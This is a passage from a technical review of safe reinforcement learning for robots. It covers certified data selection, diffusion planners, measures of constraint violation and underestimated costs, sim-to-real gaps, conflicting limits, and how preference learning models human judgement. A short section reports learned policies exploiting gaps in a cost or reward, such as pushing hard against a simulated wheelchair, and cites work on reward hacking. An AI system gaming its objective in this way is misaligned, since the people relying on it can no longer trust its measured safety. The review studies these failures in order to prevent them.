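Changing the data solved the problem on some tasks. Haroon and Fleming trained a model on comparisons of which of two clips was safer, and used it to score whole runs. They then chose a cutoff score using 200 labels, each showing whether a run had exceeded its budget. Their procedure certifies a selection of runs only if a statistical test supports the claim that at most 25% of them are over budget. It has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% are over budget.

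Four tasks passed the test. The same transformer, trained on the certified selections, stayed within budget in all 36 training runs. On CarGoal1, its cost fell to 6.8, but its return also fell, to 7.5. The selection had removed many high-reward runs from the training data along with the dangerous ones.

Selecting from recorded runs cannot add behaviour missing from them. On another button-pressing task, a policy that imitated only runs within the budget of 25 still had a cost of 32.9. The certificate covers only the recordings, not the policy trained on them. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were over the budget of 20, but the policy that imitated them had a cost of 58.9. A program supplied all the comparisons and labels, so the effect of a real user's mistakes is unknown.

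### A planner that gives up reward to meet the limit

In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much better control with data from the same public collection. Their planner kept its average cost within a limit of 10 on 36 of 38 simulated tasks, including all eight on which Haroon and Fleming's transformer failed.

The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plan for the next stretch of movement. It learns to make two kinds of prediction, one for recordings within a given cost limit and one for recordings in general. At each stage of planning, it combines them as

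(1 + w) × prediction with the limit − w × prediction without it

where w is a positive weight. This pushes the plan further towards what distinguishes runs within the limit. A second network then nudges the plan towards higher reward. To keep these nudges from making the plan unsafe, Chen and colleagues subtract a large amount from the training reward of any plan that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the robot would carry out before planning again.

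The cost limit and the reward therefore play different roles, unlike the transformer's two targets. The limit determines which recordings the plan should resemble, and the reward only adjusts the result. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two roles, the planner exceeded the limit on every task they tried.

The planner was still subject to the trade-off between return and cost in the data. On CarGoal1, it earned about half the return of a transformer in the same comparison and incurred a quarter of the cost. On the four button-pressing tasks, its normalised return was between −0.05 and 0.05, so it seems to have met the limit largely by not doing the task. The recordings determine which combinations of return and cost a robot can learn to achieve. When it cannot achieve both high return and low cost, the method determines which one it gives up.

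Chen and colleagues instead attribute the transformer's failures to small errors that accumulate when a model generates a plan one step at a time. These errors may contribute, but they are unlikely to be the main cause on CarGoal1, where the same kind of transformer stayed well within budget after training on selected data.

The planner's limit setting works for tasks where the data do contain safe and useful behaviour. In one test, Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 during a single episode, and the planner kept its cost below the current limit while earning more reward as the limit rose. They have yet to test it on a real robot. The planner makes about two decisions per second on a powerful graphics card, so an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 12 cm between decisions. Near a person, a faster safety filter would have to check the arm's movements in between.

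## Violations: how limits are broken and how that is measured

A robot can violate the limit the user has in mind, the formal constraint an engineer wrote to represent it, or a limit on a learned cost that stands in for the constraint. Violating one does not always mean violating the others.

Suppose a user wants the arm that hands them cups never to exceed 0.25 m/s when it is within 1 m of them. The engineer's constraint allows an average of two steps per episode above that speed. The robot learns from a cost model that was fitted to the user's safety labels but wrongly places the limit at 0.30 m/s.

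| Speed over the last metre | User's limit | Constraint (average of 2 steps) | Learned cost (average of 2 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 m/s | Kept | Kept (0) | Kept (0) |
| 0.5 m/s in one handover out of ten, otherwise 0.25 m/s | Broken | Kept (2) | Kept (2) |
| Always 0.28 m/s | Broken | Broken (36) | Kept (0) |

The arm in the last row exceeds the user's limit throughout the approach, but an engineer who monitored only the learned cost would see a perfect score.

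Li and colleagues state that a learned constraint should be functionally equivalent to the true one, but it can be worse than none. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), a simulated robot had to drive past hazards to a goal. Its true cost was 49 with no constraint, about 63 with constraints inferred from demonstrations by two existing methods, and 34 with the paper's own method.

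A robot trained under one formal constraint can also violate another. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robots under a constraint based on survival, then checks them against a benchmark's budget for total cost. On a task where a car must press the right button, one version of the method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward.

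### Breaches while the robot is learning

A robot that learns the cost of an action by trying it will break limits during training, and its final score does not show how often. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, therefore measured the average excess over the whole of training, as a fraction of the budget:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

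Here C is the policy's average cost at a given point in training. In a comparison of four constrained algorithms on eight tasks, one task required a humanoid to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four algorithms ended training on this task within the cost budget of 25. Three had exceeded the budget during training, one of them by an average of more than 25, and the fourth had barely learned to run.

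Some of these breaches come from trusting a single prediction. Suppose a robot has five models of how its body responds to commands, all consistent with its experience so far. For a new policy, they predict costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. The average of 1.6 is within a limit of 2, but if the fifth model is right, the policy's cost is four times the limit.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a policy to stay within budget under every sampled model. In two simulated tasks, this kept the robot safe throughout training, while constraining only the average model led to violations. They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. The car stayed safe while improving on its starting policy, whereas using only the average estimate led to higher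 costs.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also reports staying within the constraint throughout learning on real hardware. Violations during training can therefore be avoided, but both methods start from a policy already known to be safe. Vignola and colleagues argue that no policy can be certified as safe without such prior knowledge. Their guarantee also covers only the expected cost.

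### Estimates of cost that are too low

Most constrained reinforcement learning algorithms train a network, called a cost critic, to predict the future cost of each action. Because these algorithms favor actions with low predicted costs, the robot tends to choose actions whose costs the critic has underestimated, so the critic's errors do not cancel out. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8.

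Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the critic's cost predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes run with the same policy. They tested two standard algorithms, CPO and a Lagrange multiplier with PID control, and the predictions were consistently too low in the environments they used.

Their remedy stores dangerous states that the robot has visited and raises the estimated cost of similar ones. Adding a fixed amount to every estimate worked less well because it reduced performance, and violations were more frequent with an added 5 than with 3. Training two critics and using the higher prediction reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the critics make related mistakes.

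This error can occur even when the cost function is correct. Cost models fitted to people's comparisons can add a second error by underestimating the cost of the worst runs.

### Policies that exploit what the cost leaves out

A cost on the speed of the robot's hand does not limit the speed of its elbow. If swinging the elbow quickly past the person's face brings the cup sooner, training will favour that movement and the measured cost will stay at zero.

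*Into My Arms* (2026) trained a robot called AIREC to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator held the wheelchair in place, so policies learned to push hard against it to help position the person. The same push would tip over a real wheelchair. The researchers stopped this by making the simulated chair slightly larger than the real one, so a policy that avoided touching the simulated chair also stayed clear of the real one.

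They found the problem because they knew wheelchairs can tip over. Gaps that nobody thinks of are harder to find because the reported cost looks fine. The reward can have gaps too. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a robot can satisfy every constraint while exploiting a reward that fails to describe what people wanted.

### Noisy, late or missing measurements

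Suppose the arm approaches at 0.5 m/s and slows to 0.25 m/s when its camera measures the person as 1 m away. If the camera overestimates the distance by 0.1 m, the arm exceeds the limit for two steps, which uses up the budget of 2. If the reading also arrives 0.2 seconds late, the arm exceeds the limit for two more steps. The policy would have a cost of 0 with perfect sensors, but here its cost is 4.

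Benchmarks often give the policy exact positions or distance readings. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced these with camera images, rewards fell and staying within the budget became harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated robots a broken distance sensor, so the robots could detect hazards only by touching them. The paper's baseline method exceeded its budget in 14% of episodes on one navigation task and 21% on another. The layouts were also new to the robots, so the broken sensor was probably not the only cause.

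Sensor errors can also be deliberate. *TCRL* (2026) considers an attacker who alters the robot's observations, with each alteration linked to the previous one. It trains a network to estimate the highest cost such an attack could cause, and constrains that estimate instead of the ordinary cost.

### From the simulator to the real robot

A simulator's measurements are exact, but the simulated robot differs from the real one. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, two arms had to carry an object by its handles without crushing them. In simulation, limiting the grippers' movement to 2 cm kept the force below 30 N. On the real arms, the same movement could squeeze too hard because the simulator had left out a small connecting part of the gripper. The researchers prevented damage by tightening the movement limit instead of retraining.

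In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), touching the table did not harm the simulated robot hand but could detach the real hand from its coupler. The researchers added a minimum hand-to-table clearance to the software that controls the joints, without changing the policy.

In both cases, someone noticed the difference and corrected for it. *SPiDR* (2025) is designed to account for such differences during training. It was the only method that stayed within its constraint in a simulated race-car test whose physics included effects missing from the training simulator.

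Task success doesn't reliably show whether a robot still keeps within its limits after moving from simulation to hardware. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, warns that a real robot may still place objects accurately while breaking its force limits. Task success can also fall while safety holds steady. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a wheeled robot in 500 real trials. Its success rate was 90.0%, down from 98.3% in simulation, but its safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1% in simulation. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so a user's home would be a harder test.

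### Limits that no policy can meet together

Suppose the user also wants the cup within 3 seconds of the hand coming within 1 m. At 0.25 m/s the last metre takes 4 seconds, so no policy can meet both limits. An arm that keeps to the speed limit arrives 1 second, or ten steps, late. Each step at 0.5 m/s saves one step, so an arm moving at that speed must break the speed limit for ten steps to arrive on time.

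The standard theory excludes this situation. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets all the constraints, and *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) calls a similar assumption mild. The assumption may be less likely to hold when a user adds limits one at a time without checking whether they conflict.

If a robot arm can meet its deadline only by breaking its speed limit, an algorithm with a multiplier for each limit does not detect the conflict. While the arm is slow, the multiplier for lateness rises until lateness carries a larger penalty than speeding. The next policy speeds, so the multiplier for speeding rises until the arm becomes slow again. Both multipliers keep growing, and the user gets whichever policy was current when training stopped.

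The engineer's choice of units can also determine which limit the robot breaks more often, without any input from the user. If both costs count steps and each round of training finds the best policy for the current multipliers, the arm is late in about half the rounds and too fast in the other half. If the engineer measures lateness in seconds instead, the cost of a late episode falls from 10 to 1. The multiplier for lateness then rises a tenth as fast, and each unit of the multiplier adds a tenth as much to the penalty, so the arm is late in about 100 rounds for every round in which it is too fast.

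An engineer can prevent this by asking the user in advance which limit to relax if they conflict. Some methods already include such a ranking. For example, the four-legged robot Solo-12 trained with a much harsher penalty for hitting its body on the ground than for exceeding its torque limit. An algorithm could also stop and report the conflict. The method of Vignola and colleagues stops when no policy meets all its conditions, although it uses this as a sign that the robot has explored enough.

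### Four measures of violation

Let C be the cost of an episode and d the budget. Researchers mainly report four quantities:

- **Mean cost:** E[C].
- **Violation rate:** P(C > d), the share of episodes over budget.
- **Excess cost:** E[max(C − d, 0)], the average amount over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.
- **Worst case:** the largest C.

With a budget of 2 for both policies, policy A from the earlier example has a cost of 40 in 5% of handovers and 0 in the rest, while a second policy exceeds the limit for three steps in every handover.

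| | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 5% | 1.9 | 40 |
| Three steps every time | 3 | 100% | 1 | 3 |

Only Policy A meets a budget on mean cost. But a user who worries about a long, fast approach may well prefer the other policy, which never exceeds the speed limit for more than 0.3 seconds in a handover.

Excess cost combines how often a robot goes over budget with how far:

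excess cost = violation rate × average excess in the episodes over budget

Kwon and colleagues reported mean cost, violation rate and excess cost for robots that adapt to a new task from their recent history, without further training. They compared a baseline, Safe AD, with A-Lag, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely and adjusts how strongly it does so after each episode. In two of the tasks, simulated robots had to run within a speed limit they were not told.

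| | Violation rate | Average excess when over budget | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |

A-Lag had the lower mean cost on both robots, but it went over budget more often on HalfCheetah. On Ant it went over about half as often, but by twice as much each time, which is an improvement only if the user minds frequent small breaches more than rare large ones. Reporting only mean cost would have hidden these differences and made A-Lag look safer on both robots.

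The worst case is the hardest to measure, because the largest cost observed tends to grow with the number of episodes. A largest cost of 10 over 20 episodes therefore can't be compared with a largest cost of 30 over 1,000.

### What an average can hide

Mean cost is still usually the main measure of violations. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost averages less than 25 over 128 episodes. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in three of those episodes and 0 in the others would pass, with an average of 23.4.

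Many methods fail even by this lenient measure. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) compared their method with six others that learn from recorded data, on nine simulated tasks with a budget of 20. Each of the six exceeded the budget on at least one task, and the worst result was 27 times the budget.

One of the six, CPQ, exceeded the budget on only one task, but largely because it did very little. On five of the nine tasks, its reward was close to or below that of the worst recorded run. Safety scores should therefore be reported alongside task scores.

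The method of Wachi and colleagues kept its mean cost within the limit on all nine tasks. It starts from a policy that takes a target cost as an input. Because the actual cost often differs from the target, the method measures the actual cost at a few cautious targets and moves to a new target only when a statistical upper bound on its cost is within the limit. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may still occur.

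Averaging can also hide breaches during training. Suppose three successive policies have mean costs of 6, 0 and 0, with a budget of 2. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the differences from the budget and replaces a negative total with zero, which here gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) adds up only the amounts over budget, which gives 4. The second measure is better for a robot that learns near people, because an injury caused by one policy is not undone when later policies stay under budget.

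The number of training runs matters as well as the number of test episodes, because the same algorithm can produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in the next. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each task. The 95% confidence interval around the average final score was about ±90% with two runs and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

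### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a robot completes n test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Episodes without a violation | Violation rate is below |
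|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that breaks the limit in 1% of handovers still has a 37% chance of completing a test of 100 handovers without a violation. For a user who asks for ten cups a day, a violation rate of 3% means a violation about every three days, and a rate of 0.1% means one about every 100 days.

In the cup example, a handover takes 10 seconds. If resetting the arm takes another 20, 3,000 handovers take 25 hours. A single violation raises the number of handovers needed for the 0.1% claim to about 4,700. The wheeled robot's 500 trials are a large test compared with the 20 per task common on real arms. If the robot's 99.2% safety rate means that four trials were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe trials could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 2%.

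More testing helps only if the robot's true violation rate is well below the required rate. A robot with a true rate of 0.05% meets a 0.1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a violation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proves a related result for safety tests on expected cost. A policy with a smaller safety margin in simulation, or a larger gap between simulation and reality, may need more real data to pass, and no amount of data can certify an unsafe one.

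Counting steps instead of episodes does not avoid the problem. A hundred handovers contain 10,000 steps, but the steps are not independent tests, because one camera error can affect many in a row. Repeated handovers to the same person in the same chair are not fully independent either, and they reveal little about how the robot would behave with someone who leans forward.

Engineers can learn more from each real trial by recording how close the robot came to the limit. A hundred handovers with top speeds between 0.18 and 0.20 m/s are more reassuring than a hundred that reached 0.249 m/s, although neither set contains a violation. Real trials can also show whether the simulator predicts those speeds correctly. If it does, thousands of simulated handovers become better evidence about rare violations, at least in situations the simulator includes. After any retraining, the count of episodes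 without a violation has to restart from zero, so a robot that keeps learning in the home may never complete 3,000 handovers with the same policy.

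## What the methods assume about the human

A robot could complete 3,000 handovers without a violation and still alarm its user, if the limit in its software is not the one the user has in mind. To turn a person's feedback into an enforced limit, methods that learn from people rely on some or all of these premises:

1. The person has a limit, and it stays the same from day to day.
2. They can see whether a run broke it.
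3. They judge a run by the quantity that the model adds up.
4. Their mistakes are random and do not lean in one direction.
5. They weigh a rare harm by its probability.
6. They agree with the other users whose answers train the same model.
7. Neither the robot nor the interface changes their answers.

### The noisily rational person

Most preference learning treats people as noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. The probability that they choose trajectory ξ is

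P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

where the sum runs over all the options ξ′. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule. With two options it is the Bradley-Terry model, and with every possible trajectory as an option it is the formula that Scobee and Sastry applied to demonstrations.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a slow handover has a return 2 higher than a fast one. A person with β = 0 picks the slow handover half the time, rising to 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3.

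*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) leaves β out of most of its formulas because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on choices as changing β. An algorithm can therefore learn only the product of β and the reward from comparisons. Suppose two users both dislike fast handovers by 2, but the attentive user has β = 1 and the distracted user has β = 0.5. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 for both learns a reward difference of 2 for the attentive user and 1 for the distracted one. If an engineer then adds a fixed reward of 1.5 for finishing early, the robot slows down only for the attentive user.

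People can also be attentive to one thing and not another. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the behaviour its own rationality parameter:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(Σₗ βₗwₗ[φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)])

Here φₗ is a feature such as the distance to the person, wₗ is how much the user cares about it, and βₗ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βₗwₗ affects the answers, so someone who never looked at the distance answers exactly like someone who doesn't care about it.

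Their robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about, then assumes that the person considers only that feature when answering. Naming the feature helped in the user study described earlier, but in simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then shrank because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

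### A stable limit that the person can see

There is little evidence on whether people's limits are stable. In the handover-tuning study described earlier, users recognised their preferred speed better than their preferred location.

The method can still work when a user's limit varies from day to day. If a user accepts 0.25 m/s on seven days out of ten but 0.2 m/s on almost every day, an engineer can choose 0.2 m/s and lose only a little time. This requires labels from several different days. Choosing a lower speed also fails if the variation has a cause that the model leaves out. A user who wants the arm to slow down whenever they are holding a baby has a stable limit, but a model without the baby as an input will treat the variation as noise.

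Whether the second premise holds depends on what the limit concerns. People can't see the torque in a joint, and a breach that lasts one step in the cup example is over in a tenth of a second. Participants who watch animations, as in the study by Merker and colleagues, don't experience an arm coming towards them either.

Part of the solution is to ask people only for what they alone can judge. The user needs to establish the acceptable speed only once, by labeling clips in which the differences are easy to see. Sensors in the arm can then check the speed at every step far more reliably than the user could.

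### Judging by what happened or by what could have happened

The usual model assumes that people compare partial returns, meaning the rewards added up over each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip fell short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the best return obtainable from state s. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

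regret = V*(start) − [return in the clip + V*(end)]

and the probability of preferring A is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

Suppose the only reward is −1 for each step in which the arm breaks the speed limit near the person, and that the arm can brake at 1 m/s². Clip A starts with the arm at rest and ends with it 1.2 m from the person, approaching at 1 m/s. The arm has not broken the limit yet, but it will break it for about five steps even with full braking. Clip B starts with the arm already inside the 1 m zone, moving at 0.55 m/s, and the arm brakes as hard as it can for three steps.

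| | Return in the clip | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speeding towards the person | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| B: braking as hard as possible | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose clip A with probability 0.95, while the regret model predicts that they will choose clip B with probability 0.99. Knox and colleagues make the same point by comparing a car that is about to hit a wall with one that escapes with a scrape. They suspect that most readers will prefer the second.

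People also compared clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, and regret predicted their answers better than partial return did. The rewards learned under the regret model also tended to produce better policies. In theory, unlimited answers based on regret are enough to find a reward with the same best policies as the true one, but even unlimited answers based on partial return may not be.

The regret model assumes people know what the best possible behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption is less accurate when people lack expertise. Someone who doesn't know how quickly a robot arm can brake may reject a safe movement or approve a dangerous one.

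Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret model in 2023, avoids having to calculate V*. The loss in expected return from an action, compared with the best action, is its advantage with the sign reversed. When training includes a bonus for randomness, the advantage under the best policy π* equals α log π*(a|s), where α is the weight of that bonus. The log-probabilities of a policy can therefore take the place of regret:

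P(A ≻ B) = σ(α[Σ log π(a|s) over A − Σ log π(a|s) over B])

Training adjusts the policy until this formula predicts people's answers. After a takeover, Cai and colleagues apply a loss of the same form to predicted states, with clips of one step. The method is simple, but it produces no reward or cost that an engineer could check against a user's limit.

Algorithms that assume partial return may learn something other than a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the algorithm interprets their answers as partial return. The algorithm then learns approximately the advantage of each action. This can still guide a robot well under the same conditions, but advantages depend on the best behaviour at the time, so they may be out of date if the user moves their chair or the robot gets a faster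 arm.

The same confusion can distort a learned cost. A user who sees clip A may well label it unsafe, although the arm has not broken the limit. The cost model would then assign a cost to fast movement at 1.2 m, and warning signs would count towards a budget meant only for breaches. This error is on the safe side, because it makes the robot slow down earlier. Showing complete runs that start from the same state avoids the problem, because the two models then agree if nothing happens by chance, but the user has to watch for longer.

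Cao and colleagues also report a gap between return and human judgement in a test on a simulated robot arm. In some comparisons, most of their volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, even though the screen showed both totals. They explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. However, the study had only five volunteers and gives no count of such choices. The benchmark's designers had also defined the return without including smoothness, which the volunteers may simply have valued. Valuing smoothness would be different from judging by regret, but it would make a model of partial return just as inaccurate.

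### Training people to fit the model

If people don't judge as the algorithm assumes, researchers can change the algorithm or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the scoring rules of a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, gains points for coins and for reaching its destination, and loses points for moving. Participants then compared short paths. Because everyone had learned the same rules, the researchers could calculate which path each preference model predicted they would choose.

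The experiments tested three kinds of intervention. In the first, the screen showed the partial return or the regret of each path. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, then judged paths in the same game or a new one. In the third, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

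The table shows how often the target model, without any allowance for noise, predicted people's choices.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
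| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return, which supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues. But people could learn to judge by partial return, and even changing the question they were asked moved them somewhat towards it. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Participants trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return.

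People trained in partial return gave answers that fitted that model well, but the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often than the control group's did. The clips contained too few cases in which one path ended early. Without such cases, the partial-return model cannot determine the constant it may add to each step's reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

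Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. But participants trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. Partial return also seems the wrong rule to teach for a safety limit, because people following it would ignore an arm that is about to hit them. It may be better to ask separately, for each clip, whether the arm broke the limit and whether the user would have stopped it.

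### Mistakes that more answers cannot fix

The noisily rational model assumes that people make mistakes mainly when two options are nearly equal, but people also make them on easy questions. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by reversing a fixed share of a simulated labeller's answers on a button-pressing task. A standard preference method succeeded in 16% of trials with 10% of answers reversed, and in 2.3% with 15% reversed. Starting from a rough reward written by hand raised these success rates to 98.8% and 46.0%, so prior knowledge can compensate for some careless answers.

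Random mistakes average out over many labels if the model allows for them, but systematic ones do not. Suppose the camera angle makes the arm look slower than it is, and the user accepts 0.30 m/s, thinking it is 0.25 m/s. With a thousand labels, the model would estimate the limit precisely, but at 0.30 m/s. The labels alone would not reveal this error, but a second camera angle might.

Preferences can also be circular. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of methods for language models, explain that this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a user who prefers whichever handover is better on at least two of three criteria can prefer handover A to B, B to C, and C to A.

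| Handover | Speed | Distance | Tilt of the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a user comparing three handovers of a cup prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of returns can match all three preferences, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these answers would give all three handovers the same return. If the cup must never tilt too far, these returns would not distinguish a handover that breaks this limit from one that respects it. Asking about each criterion separately, as Torne and colleagues did, prevents this particular failure.

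### Rare harms

If a handover bumps the person in one run out of a hundred, an expected-cost budget multiplies the harm by 0.01. Psychologists have found that people don't weigh harm this way, because they give rare events too much weight and mind losses more than they value equal gains.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study what happens when an algorithm ignores this. They use cumulative prospect theory, in which a person weighs a probability p roughly as

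w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

and multiplies losses by a factor λ. (The full theory also bends the scale of gains and losses slightly and ranks the outcomes before weighting them.) Take λ = 2.25 and an exponent of 0.69, which are Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses. A 1% chance of a collision then counts as 5.7%, and loss aversion raises its effect to about 13 times what the probability alone would justify. At a 50% chance, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.

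An algorithm that assumes people weigh harms by their probability would infer that this user considers a collision 13 times as bad in one comparison and twice as bad in another. No single value for a collision fits both comparisons, so the learned reward is wrong for at least one of them.

Tung and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. For each of seven possible movements, they simulated 50 outcomes and recorded features such as clearance, progress and collisions. When the users were risk-sensitive, an algorithm that fitted prospect theory did much better than the ordinary algorithm, and continued to do better as the number of comparisons grew. The ordinary algorithm did better when the users weighed harms by their probability, because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

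All of these users were simulated, and the risk-sensitive ones followed the same theory that the better algorithm assumed. The experiment therefore shows how much the mismatch would matter if people behave this way around robots, but not whether they do. The simulated users also knew the probability of every outcome, whereas a person watching clips sees only what happened. If a handover bumps the person 1% of the time, 20 clips of it have an 82% chance of showing no bump.

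People may also disagree about whether a robot should correct for this attitude or respect it. A user who dreads a rare collision may understand the odds and still want the robot to avoid it, almost regardless of what else it must give up. An engineer can accommodate such a user with a chance constraint or a limit on the worst episodes instead of an average. The algorithm of Tung and colleagues tries to separate what the user values from how they treat risk, which at least makes the choice explicit.

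### What disagreement among users means

Suppose a manufacturer collects comparisons from thousands of homes, and half the answers favour handover A while half favour handover B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such data cannot show why people disagree if the answers are anonymous and everyone has to choose. At least three explanations fit equally well:

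| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers inconsistently | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly want A and half firmly want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An engineer should average out the answers if people are inconsistent, adapt the robot to each home if they firmly disagree with each other, and ask a different question if they have no preference. Anonymous forced choices provide only the information in the first column.

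The other two columns show what is missing. Asking some people the same question twice measures how much of the disagreement is lasting, and letting them decline to choose shows how many have no preference. In simulations with 512 ordinary answers and up to 64 of each extra kind per question, only the combination reliably identified the right response. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make an inconsistent person appear to have a lasting preference.

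Even a full set of comparisons can fail to distinguish types of user. Suppose the robot can put the cup in the user's left hand, in their right hand or on the table. In one town, half the users prefer left, then table, then right, and the other half prefer right, then table, then left. In another town, half prefer table, then left, then right, and the other half prefer right, then left, then table. Every comparison between two options splits evenly in both towns, yet half the users in the second town like the table least and nobody in the first town does.

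Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying types of user requires rankings of three or more options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who also conclude that two-way comparisons can be insufficient and recommend richer feedback. In the example of the two towns, recording which answers came from the same person would be enough. A robot in one home can do this easily, and Lin and Brown's method, which learns skills from a crowd, relies on such records.

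People also differ more in their absolute judgements than in their comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied how people judge images. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared images, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. If robot users are similar, they may agree about which handover is gentler but disagree about which is gentle enough, which is the judgement needed to set a limit.

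### Answers that depend on the robot and the interface

Changing the question can have unintended effects. In a version of the grid game with random outcomes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider each path's actual outcome, including luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which disregards luck. They also cite studies in which annotators who believed they were training an AI system overrode their own judgement to teach it what they thought it should learn. A parent might likewise reject every fast handover for a child's sake, even though they would accept one themselves.

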